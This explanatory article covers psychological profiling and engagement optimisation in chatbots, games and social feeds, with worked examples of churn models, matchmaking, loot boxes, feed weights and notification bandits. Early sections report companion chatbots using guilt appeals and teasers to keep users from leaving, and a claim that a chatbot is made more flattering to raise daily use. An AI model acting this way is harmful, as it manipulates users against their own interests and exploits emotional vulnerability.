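# Psychological profiling and engagement optimisation in conversational AI systems

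## What are psychological profiling and engagement optimisation?

Psychological profiling means inferring a person's traits, moods, needs or vulnerabilities from data about them. Engagement optimisation means changing a product, by hand or by algorithm, so that people use it more. Makers of games and social media have long done both. Both are also possible in conversational AI systems, which are chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Replika, that answer in ordinary language. People write to these chatbots about private matters in their own words, and the chatbots can reply much as a friend would.

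A hypothetical example shows how profiling and engagement optimisation can combine. A woman opens a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character, and writes for forty minutes about a break-up. Near midnight she types that she is going to bed. The character replies, "Already? I was just about to tell you what I think he really meant." She stays another ten minutes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports teasers like this one, guilt appeals and similar tactics in replies to 37% of 1,200 farewells across the most-downloaded companion apps.

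The company behind the app would store that evening as numbers. The messages she sent, the fifty minutes she spent and the fact that she was active that day all count as engagement, the measured use of a product. If she comes back after a set time, such as a week, she counts towards retention, the share of users who return. If she stops coming, she counts towards churn, the share who leave. Behavioural analytics means recording and modelling what users do in order to predict what they will do next. The company might learn, for instance, that people who write late at night tend to return the following evening.

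The company could evaluate the teasing reply with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Half the users who say goodbye get a plain "good night" and the other half get the teaser. Because users are assigned by chance, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the reply. The conclusion depends on which measure the company compares, because the teaser could lengthen tonight's session but lose the company users by next month. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same tactics that kept people chatting also raised their stated intention to quit the app.

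Large apps do this routinely. In Deceptive Patterns' *A primer on design industry terminology*, the designer Harry Brignull describes companies that record what people click and scroll through, enrol them in tests every day, and judge a product by its daily and monthly active users. He adds that the same methods can help or harm users, depending on what the business owner wants.

### The loop

Much the same four steps recur in a game, a social feed and a chatbot:

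1. Record behaviour: log what the user does, when, and for how long.
2. Predict the next action, such as the chance that this user leaves within a minute or fails to return this week.
3. Intervene by changing something the user meets, whether a reward, a post, a notification or a line of dialogue.
4. Measure the result, keep the change if use went up, and feed the new records into the next prediction.

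The ride-hailing company Uber is an example from outside chatbots. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) reports that when drivers tried to log out at the end of a shift, the app might tell them that demand was very high in their area, or that they were $10 short of making $330. The app had a record of the driver's earnings, could predict from the tap on the log-out button that the driver was about to stop, and intervened with the message. A companion app can predict departures even more easily, since many of its users say that they are leaving.

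Designers can run this loop by hand or leave it to an algorithm. Either way, nobody needs to understand why a change worked. Brignull calls some of the resulting designs profitable accidents. For example, a careless writer leaves the recurring charges in a subscription offer unclear, revenue jumps, and the business comes to rely on the money without knowing where it comes from.

### Profiles and the data in them

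Profiling describes a person and optimisation changes a product, and each can exist without the other, though people often speak of them as one thing. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the EU's data-protection authorities in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, explains that a data broker is profiling people when it sorts them into segments by their interests and sells the lists. The broker may have no product whose use it wants to increase. A company whose A/B test favours a teasing farewell can give that farewell to every user without profiling any of them.

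The audit of companion apps hints that this second situation is real. The simulated users in it exchanged only four pairs of messages with a chatbot before saying goodbye, which leaves little material for a profile, and the hooks came anyway. (The audit cannot settle whether the companies had designed or tested those lines, or whether the language models had simply picked them up from the way people talk.)

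A psychological profile is a stored or inferred description of a person's traits, moods, needs or vulnerabilities. For traits, psychologists' standard scheme is the Big Five:

- openness, roughly curiosity and a taste for new ideas
- conscientiousness, or orderliness and self-discipline
- extraversion
- agreeableness, or warmth and readiness to cooperate
- neuroticism, a proneness to worry and low mood

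Each is a scale on which everyone falls somewhere, and a person's position changes slowly over the years. Moods change by the hour and may be more useful to someone choosing when to send a message. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about working out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless" from their posts, pictures and activity. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target advertisements on that basis.

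The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party distinguishes data that people provide, data that a company observes, and data that it derives or infers. In the invented case, the woman states that her partner has left. The app logs that she wrote at 11.50 p.m., in long messages, for the third night in a row. From these the company might infer that she is lonely, that she would score high on neuroticism, or that she is likely to pay for a subscription. She knows what she stated and could guess what the app logged, but she will probably never see the inferences, and they may be wrong. With chatbots these categories overlap, because a sentence that someone writes to say one thing can be evidence of something else.

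Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *Chapter I General provisions*, defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, particularly to analyse or predict matters such as their health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. The Regulation's examples do not include personality, but *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, a plain-language version from the British regulator, the ICO, lists it first. Processing counts as profiling only if it evaluates the person, so a shop that counts its customers by age for its statistics is not profiling them. An authority that fines a driver on the evidence of one speed camera is not necessarily profiling the driver, but it would be if it tracked the driver's habits over time and set the fine accordingly. By the same reasoning, a chatbot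 profiles a user if it scores how lonely she is, but probably not if it only stores the name of her former partner.

### How the products earn money

Whether a company wants longer conversations depends largely on who pays it and for what. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes companion apps as built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship, whereas a session with a general assistant such as ChatGPT can end once it has answered a question. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. MiniMax, the Chinese company that makes the companion app Talkie, lists all three among its sources of income, with tokens as the currency for in-app purchases.

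Advertising rewards longer use most directly, because the company can show more advertisements. In-app purchases reward it when users decide to buy during the conversation, for example when a character offers a picture that costs tokens. With a flat monthly subscription, someone who chats for ten hours pays the same as someone who chats for ten minutes but costs more to serve, so the company gains from renewals rather than from longer use itself. It may still try to increase use if its heavy users are the ones who renew, or if free users upgrade when they reach a usage limit.

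Computing costs weaken the incentive to maximise engagement. An extra minute of scrolling costs a social network almost nothing, but every conversation adds to a chatbot company's computing bill, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out about one of the best-known companion apps. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to 杨 (2026), in *Character.AI破产启示录*, it had over 20 million monthly users who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, but only about 139,000 subscribers, and it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reported that its monthly advertising income had grown from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, but it was still losing $8 million a month.

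By those figures, the company spent about 35 cents per user per month on computing and earned 12 or 13 cents from advertising. These estimates are rough because the reports disagree about its total revenue and costs. The company blamed its failure on legal, regulatory and operational obstacles, so the failure is weak evidence about engagement as a business, though it does show that very heavy use is not necessarily profitable.

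General assistants earn money from a wider set of customers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products, and usage-based fees from developers. Advertising, the newest of these, reached an annualised $1 billion by the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after launch. In early December OpenAI's finance chief put it at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), but that figure projects a Cyber Monday spike over a whole year. The rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

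In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced advertisements for only the free tier and the cheapest paid tier, and promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A researcher who had quit the company replied in an essay carried by DT Next that, according to others' reporting, OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. Both statements can be true, because a company can try to bring people back every day without optimising for how long they stay. Daily active users and time spent are both measures of engagement.

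ChatGPT is far larger than any companion app. More than 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October 2026. The best overall count for companion apps measures visits rather than people. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) scanned 110 platforms and estimated 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, at an average of 3.5 minutes per session. That average is much lower than Character.AI's 75 minutes a day. The units differ, and it seems likely that people spend a long time on a small number of apps and only look briefly at many others. MiniMax's figure of 212 million users doesn't show how many people use companion apps, because it includes everyone who has ever used any of the company's products.

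### Dark patterns and manipulation

Designers had a name for dishonest ways of keeping customers well before chatbots became popular. *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010), a blog post published that July, proposed the term "dark patterns" for interfaces carefully crafted to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise have done. Its everyday examples included airlines that slip insurance into the basket and mailing lists that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. Brignull was concerned with techniques used by legitimate companies, rather than sloppy design or outright scams.

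Brignull now prefers "deceptive pattern". In legal work he uses "deceptive or manipulative pattern", because some of these designs don't deceive anyone. People still use the older term, "dark pattern", and its usual meaning has widened to any interface or conversational design that steers users against their own interests. De Freitas and colleagues apply it to the farewell hook, which consists only of words.

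Manipulation is hard to define if a design can be manipulative without deceiving. Susser and colleagues start from two more familiar kinds of influence, persuasion and coercion. Persuading people means appealing openly to their judgement with reasons or incentives, while coercing them means leaving them no acceptable alternative. A car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late persuades them if she argues that summer evenings bring more commissions or offers overtime pay, and coerces them if she threatens their jobs. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account when they decide.

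On this account, manipulation is hidden influence that steers people's decisions without their awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they think or feel. The manipulator must intend the influence to stay hidden, but manipulation need not involve a false belief or be tailored to the individual. The authors think closer tailoring makes it more effective and more worrying, which is why a psychological profile would matter. For the same reason, they regard the practice described in the leaked Facebook document as manipulative beyond doubt, if Facebook engaged in it.

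The teasing farewell is a harder case because the woman can read the words but cannot see why she got them. Susser and colleagues have a test for such partly hidden influences. A graphic health warning is not a hidden influence, even if smokers don't understand its psychology, because they correctly assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed the government to print the warnings. By this test, the farewell is manipulative if the woman takes it for friendly interest and the company chose it to lengthen sessions.

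But suppose she recognises a farewell hook and stays anyway. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that tactics can manipulate people who notice them. In one of his cases, a marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. In another, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father openly guilt-trips his daughter out of a holiday in New York.

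Susser and colleagues had already considered the guilt trip and denied that it was manipulation. If the daughter could not resist, they argued, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted for bad reasons. Klenk objects that a scheme would then stop being manipulation once its victim saw through it, so whether a company had manipulated its users would depend on how alert they were. Governments might also conclude that they need only educate the public. The objection is somewhat weaker because Susser and colleagues also describe manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company can be guilty of those even if some users notice what it is doing. But the objection remains strong for a hook that works even though nearly everyone recognises it.

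Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and does not care whether the chosen method shows that person any reason to do it. This fits engagement optimisation rather well. A company can keep whichever farewell message holds users longest without considering whether they have a reason to stay, and it would then count as manipulating them even if nobody there meant to hide anything. The definition is very broad, and Klenk accepts that it also covers parents who steer small children without explaining themselves, which he suspects is often permissible. So although a farewell hook fairly easily counts as manipulation on his definition, it takes a further argument to show that it wrongs users.

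## How do games and social media keep people coming back?

Several game companies and social networks have published how they predict what people will do next and how they act on those predictions, in some cases including the calculations. These methods are easiest to see in games, because a game company can watch a player lose interest from one match to the next.

### Predicting who will leave a game

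An online game continually sends its maker records, called telemetry, of what each player does. A record might show that an account started a match at 8.14 p.m., lost it, and then looked at the shop for twelve seconds without buying anything. Analysts condense these records into a list of numbers for each player, such as days since the last session, matches played this week, recent losses and money spent.

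A churn model turns that list into a probability that the player will leave. The company must first define leaving, because most players stop playing without closing their accounts. It might choose seven days without a match. It then uses old records, which show who came back, to find the weights that would have best predicted this. One common method, logistic regression, multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z).

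Suppose a company's model starts z at −2.1 and adds 0.3 for each day since a player's last session and 0.4 for each loss in their last three matches. Ana has been away for three days after losing twice. Her z is −2.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = −0.4, so her churn risk is 40%. Without the two losses, it would be 23%. The model does not show that losing makes Ana quit. Tired players may both lose more and quit more, in which case the prediction would be just as good but letting her win would not keep her.

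These models can be fairly weak. *CognitionNet* (2025) used a year of records from a platform where people play games of skill for cash. The business had labelled players by whether they carried on, cut back sharply or left. The first model had trouble getting above 60% accuracy. The best predictors were the time since the last game, the entry fee a player was willing to pay and the player's net winnings. Data on how people played, such as whether they dropped a bad hand, added little accuracy.

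Many churn studies take one snapshot of each customer and give it one label, according to *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (2026). The paper's method moves a window forward through the records and re-estimates the risk of a customer leaving as new activity arrives, so a company could notice Ana's risk rising while she still plays.

### What an offer is worth

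The same paper gives the usual reason for predicting churn, which is that a company can then focus on the customers most at risk. Doing so can waste money. Suppose Ana is worth $20 to the company if she stays, and a bundle of free coins costing $0.50 would cut her risk of leaving from 40% to 30%. That cut is worth 0.10 × $20 = $2, so the company gains $1.50 after paying for the coins. The table compares her with two other players who are also worth $20.

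| Player | Risk without the offer | Risk with the offer | Value of the change | After the $0.50 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 30% | $2.00 | +$1.50 |
| Ben | 90% | 88% | $0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Cleo | 15% | 5% | $2.00 | +$1.50 |

The company needs to know how much the offer of coins changes each player's risk of leaving. If it went by risk alone, it would send the coins to Ben first and to Cleo last, even though Ben has more or less decided to go and the coins hardly affect him.

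A churn model predicts which players are likely to leave, but not how much an offer would change their chance of staying. To measure that, the company has to run an A/B test of the offer and check which kinds of player stayed more often because of it. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used this kind of analysis in two field experiments. The customers at highest risk of leaving were not necessarily the best ones to target, and companies did better by targeting those who responded most, whatever their risk.

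In an experiment reported in *Churn prediction for high-value players in casual social games*, Runge, Gao and colleagues (2014) gave free in-game currency to players who their model predicted would leave. The currency had no significant effect on churn or revenue. However, players were more likely to respond to messages sent shortly before their predicted departure, so the prediction was still useful for timing contact.

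To personalise offers, a company estimates how a given player would respond to a 20% discount, a bundle or a free item, and sends whichever has the highest expected profit. It may learn that a discount is wasted on people who would have paid full price. If a player is worth $2,000 to the company, an offer that lowers the risk of them leaving by one percentage point is worth $20. The company therefore directs the most effort at its heaviest spenders, and its calculation doesn't distinguish a wealthy enthusiast from someone who cannot stop.

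Live experiments are slow, and researchers are trying to replace some of them with simulated players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a project that trained language models on the behaviour of real players in a massively multiplayer game, so that developers could see simulated reactions to a change before making it. According to the survey, models of what players enjoy need to be checked against those players. In one comparison across 121 new strategy games, models that reasoned better about optimal play were not reliably closer to human judgements.

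### Matching players to keep them playing

Besides sending offers, a studio can change the game a player experiences. Most competitive online games try to pair opponents of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer a fair match. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) questioned this assumption and proposed engagement-optimised matchmaking, which pairs players to minimise churn. Several of the paper's authors worked at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA).

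In a popular EA game, players' risk of leaving depended on their recent results. Among those who had lost three matches in a row, 5.1% stopped playing for at least seven days, compared with 3.7% after three wins and 2.6% or 2.7% after two losses followed by a win. Players who had won twice and then lost were nearly as likely to stop (4.9%) as those who had lost all three matches.

These figures show how the method would treat two players, Ana, who has just lost twice, and Dan, who has just won twice. If Ana wins their match, her risk becomes 2.7% and his 4.9%, a total of 7.6 percentage points. If Dan wins, her risk is 5.1% and his is 3.7%, a total of 8.8. Ignoring draws, a fair match between them has an expected total of 8.2, but a match that Ana has an 80% chance of winning has an expected total of about 7.8. An engagement-optimised system would therefore tend to give Ana an opponent she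 can beat and Dan one who will beat him.

The full method does this for everybody in the waiting pool at once. A skill model estimates each possible pair's chances of a win, loss or draw, and a churn model estimates how likely each player is to stop playing after each result. An algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest combined risk, with each player in exactly one pair. Chen and colleagues mention that a studio could optimise for something other than churn, such as playing time or spending.

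They tested the idea in a simulation, using data from 36.9 million one-against-one matches played by 1.68 million players in the first half of 2016. They defined churn as playing no such match within eight hours, so a player who stopped for a night's sleep would count as having churned. They drew pools of 100 to 500 simulated players, matched them by each method, and repeated this 10,000 times for each pool size. In pools of 500, an average of 261.2 players kept playing under the new method, compared with 259.2 under skill matching and 259.7 under random matching.

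The new method retained about 0.7% more players per round than skill matching in the four larger pool sizes, but about 1% fewer in the smallest. The paper also gives a figure of 15%, which was calculated by compounding the 0.7% over twenty rounds within eight hours, not by simulating those rounds.

A more basic reason for caution is that the simulation used the same churn model to pair players and to determine which of them left, so it assumes that the model is right about the effect of winning and losing. If losing is only correlated with quitting, as with the tired players, real people would not respond as the simulated ones did. A live A/B test could settle this, but the paper does not report one. It also does not say that EA ever used the system in a game, so it is evidence that people at a large publisher worked out how to do this, but not that any player has been matched this way.

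### Loot boxes and other variable rewards

A variable reward is one whose timing or size the user cannot predict. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described pigeons that pecked at a disc for food. The birds paused after each meal when food came after a fixed number of pecks, but pecked quickly and with few pauses when the number varied unpredictably. Slot machines pay out on a similar pattern, as do games in which a defeated monster occasionally drops a rare sword. However, experiments on pigeons alone cannot show how strongly any particular game keeps people playing.

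A loot box is a variable reward: players pay, directly or through in-game currency, for a box with random contents. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the character a player wants. On average it takes 100 boxes, or $200, to get the character, but 37% of players would still not have it after 100 boxes, and 13% after 200. Some games cap the number of boxes a player might need by guaranteeing the item after a set number of failures, which also gives players close to the cap a reason to keep buying.

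Paid loot boxes resemble gambling closely enough that Belgium has treated them as illegal gambling since 2018. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. One measure accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in the other (η² = 0.054). The relationship was much weaker for spending on other in-game items (η² = 0.004), so the link with loot boxes does not simply reflect a general tendency to spend money in games.

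Later surveys have mostly produced similar results. A meta-analysis by Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021) found a small to moderate average correlation of 0.26 between loot-box spending and problem gambling, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. This is far too weak to identify a problem gambler from a list of purchases, but it is consistent and may matter a lot for revenue. Close, Spicer and colleagues (2021), in *Secondary analysis of loot box data*, found that about 5% of buyers accounted for around half of all spending in their data. Heavy spending was associated with gambling problems but not with higher income.

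The cause of the association is harder to establish. Loot boxes might accustom people to gambling, people who already gamble too much might seek out loot boxes, or impulsive people might be prone to both. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes at the start were more likely to have taken up gambling by the end. Existing gamblers buying loot boxes are therefore less likely to explain the whole association. Impulsiveness could still explain the result, because an impulsive person might buy loot boxes first and start gambling later.

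The direction of causation may affect a company's responsibility less than it seems. If loot boxes create gambling problems, the company causes harm. If the loot boxes attract people who already have such problems, the company profits disproportionately from those people. Zendle and Cairns thought there might be good reason to regulate loot boxes in either case.

### Streaks

A streak is the number of days in a row that someone has used an app. Unlike a loot box, it is predictable. A user with a 36-day streak knows that one lesson today will make it 37 and that missing a day will reset it. The streak gives the user something to lose, and losing it seems worse the longer it gets.

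In seven studies reported in *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2023) found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log displayed an intact streak than a broken one, even if their past behaviour was the same. Keeping the streak had become a goal of its own. For companies that use streaks, this means that a user who breaks one may lose a reason to return. Letting people repair a broken streak reduced the effect, which may be why some apps offer or sell repairs.

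### How a feed ranks posts

Unlike most games, a social network has to choose which of thousands of available posts to show. It usually predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

A simple formula might give a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is a pleasant holiday photo, which the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. Post B is an irritating opinion, with a 3% chance of each.

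- Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
- Post B: 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.33

Post B ranks higher, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. With equal weights, post A would score 0.11 and post B 0.06. Post B moves ahead once a reply counts for more than 3.5 likes. The probabilities come from a model trained on behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights and so decide what kind of post the feed favours. A reply doesn't necessarily mean that the user was glad to see the post.

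Real formulas have more terms. Twitter (now X) published one in 2023. According to CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, it gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a like half the weight of a retweet, so a reply counted as much as 54 likes. A reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 150 likes.

X released a new version of its code in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks, PPC Land (2026) reported. The final score was still a weighted combination of predicted actions. Researchers said the code did not help them much in understanding how X worked, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X did not add the working weights until 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

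*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, describes what happens when someone opens the feed. The system gathers a few thousand posts, and for each one a model predicts about sixty things, including the chance of a like, a reply, a copied link, a block or a report, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it. The system adds up the weighted predictions and then adjusts the scores, for example by multiplying those of posts from strangers by 0.75 and marking down repeated posts by the same author. It selects 50 posts and normally shows 35.

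X has changed the weights several times since then. The newest figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which describes a release from late November or early December 2026. Mick, the user who wrote it, reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude. The last two columns of the table show each weight divided by the weight of a like in the same release.

| Predicted action | Weight in August | Weight in newest release | In likes, August | In likes, newest |
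|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply, where the two users follow each other | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |

Mick says that "not interested" now lowers a post's score by more. The penalty has grown in points and relative to replies, but it equals slightly fewer likes than in August because the weight of a like has grown by a larger proportion. In August, an ordinary reply between people who do not follow each other had a weight of 5, equal to ten likes, which is also the ratio in the example of posts A and B.

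The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Many users missed this after the August release and repeated that one report cancels 468 likes, since a report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score at all. In the newest version, a 1% chance that someone will choose "not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.56, about as much as a 79% chance of a like would raise it.

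Heavy weights on replies also give people a reason to write posts designed to get replies, and X now appears to be trying to discourage this. The newest release checks whether a post has been labelled as pushing people to reply, share or click. According to its description, a post with such a label gets no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because the public code is missing one of the switches that control it.

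The most important change since 2023 is probably how X's formula treats viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, observed that the 2023 formula did not seem to use predictions of whether someone would pause on a post. It approved of this because people can't help staring at some trashy content that they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code did include viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second. If the prediction enters the formula as plain seconds, ten seconds of viewing add as much as an 8% chance of a like. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

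### How apps choose notifications

A feed can only influence people who have opened the app, so companies also send re-engagement prompts, which are messages meant to bring back users who have left or keep those who are leaving. The language-learning app Duolingo has explained in unusual detail how it chooses its prompts. It keeps a pool of reminder templates, some in the voice of cartoon characters. One example collected by the industry site Deconstructor of Fun reads, "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak."

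Duolingo used to pick a message template at random, but then switched to a bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far. Duolingo's algorithm makes the same trade-off between templates, counting a template as successful if the user completes a lesson soon afterwards. Unlike an ordinary A/B test, which usually splits users in fixed proportions until the end, a bandit sends more people the better messages while it is still learning.

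The standard method would settle on one winning template and keep sending it. Boykis, in a newsletter about the system, explains that this fails at Duolingo because learners respond to variety. Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, therefore subtracted a penalty from the score of any template the user has seen recently. The penalty halves each time a set number of days passes. For example, if the best template has a score of 5 and a fresh penalty of 4, it ranks below a template with a score of 3 that the user has not seen for months. After one half-life the two are level, and after another the best template leads again. The algorithm picks at random but favours high scores, so weaker templates are still tried occasionally.

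Another difficulty is that some templates suit only certain users. *Summary of system*, by andymakes, gives the example of a reminder for people whose streak is about to end. These people have practised every day and would probably have practised today without a reminder, which makes the template look better than it is. So the algorithm compares what happened when it sent a template with what happened when it could have sent that template but chose another. As in the case of Ana and Ben, this corrects for how active the recipients already are, so that the result reflects how much the message changes their behaviour.

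Duolingo tested the system in a live experiment, and Yancey and Settles reported that it raised daily active users by 0.5% and retention of new users by 2% compared with an already strong earlier method. A 0.5% increase is small, but for an app with ten million daily users it would mean 50,000 more people a day, just from choosing better wording. The company also tracked how many lessons people completed, which is closer to what they came for than opening the app. It's less clear that they enjoyed the reminders. Boykis often receives one that causes a "super guilty" feeling every time. Duolingo Research released data on 200 million reminders sent over 35 days, including which template each user received and whether they responded within two hours.

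Other systems decide when to send a message. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues timed Twitter notifications using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the longer-term results of its choices. The method improved retention in an experiment on the live service. They wanted to avoid sending too many notifications, because annoyed users turn them off. In *Push Notifications*, Yan points out that the company permanently loses its means of reaching users who do this, and that most recommendation systems still focus too much on the immediate response.

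## Does heavy use show that people want a product?

Companies often defend optimising for engagement by saying that people use what they value. In February 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in a Los Angeles trial about whether the company's platforms addict and harm children. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he defended the "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more." Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable.

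OpenAI reasons similarly about return visits. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users have done what they came for. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

Economists call the idea behind this revealed preference: people's choices reveal what they prefer. Written out, the argument is:

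1. People freely choose whether to use a product and when to stop.
2. They choose, and return to, what they value.
3. So the more people use a product, the more they value it.

This is a reasonable starting point, and a convenient one, because a company can measure how long everyone uses a product but can get only a few people to answer a survey. However, Zuckerberg assumes that value leads to use. Even if he is right, use indicates value only if nothing else makes people use a product more. Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, asked him whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that," and added that he didn't think it applied.

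### Do people choose how long they stay?

People who freely choose how long to spend on an app should have little use for a tool that locks them out of it. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered such a tool in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2020. All participants installed an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

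A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each of these apps, starting the next day. The phone blocked an app once they reached its limit. 89% set limits without being paid to, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

The economists also tested whether phone use is habit-forming. They paid some participants, again chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using their phones 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that current use depends partly on past use.

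In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the same economists attribute 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems that habit makes worse. They estimated this share by fitting an economic model to the results and using it to calculate how much people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. The 16% fall is a more direct measurement, though it may be larger than an ordinary screen-time setting would achieve, because the researchers guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. The sample did not represent American adults, but reweighting it to match the population raised the estimate.

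Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. So premise 1 is roughly true of some users and clearly false of others, and a company that measures only time spent cannot tell which users are which.

People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. The economists put the cost of these self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of what individual platforms are worth to their American users, beyond what those users pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

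### A model of two selves

Even a company that only wants to make its users happy can misjudge what they want if it relies on what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guests may have been hoping someone would take it away. Refilling an empty bowl of salad would have been fine.

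In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgement counts as what the user really wants. The user looks at a series of items, such as videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model uses four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
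- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the authors call "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). This gives the expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net benefit, S:

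T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user gains v̄ − W from each wanted item and loses W on each unwanted item, which takes time and gives nothing in return. If S would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose Eva watches short videos, and W is 1. The table shows what happens when the company changes her feed in different ways.

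| Feed | q | p | v̄ | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 2.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Padded out | 0.875 | 0 | 1.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Hard to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Very hard to stop | 0.75 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes double Eva's viewing. One of them also doubles her benefit, but padding cuts it by a third and the hard-to-stop feed cuts it by two thirds. All three would do equally well in an A/B test that counted videos. With the last feed, she would watch 13 videos per visit and be worse off for it, so she quits. The model therefore also explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

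Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general condition for this conflict. If a company picks the content that maximises engagement when other available content would benefit users more, then, compared with the most beneficial content, its choice must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with items of lower value. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough.

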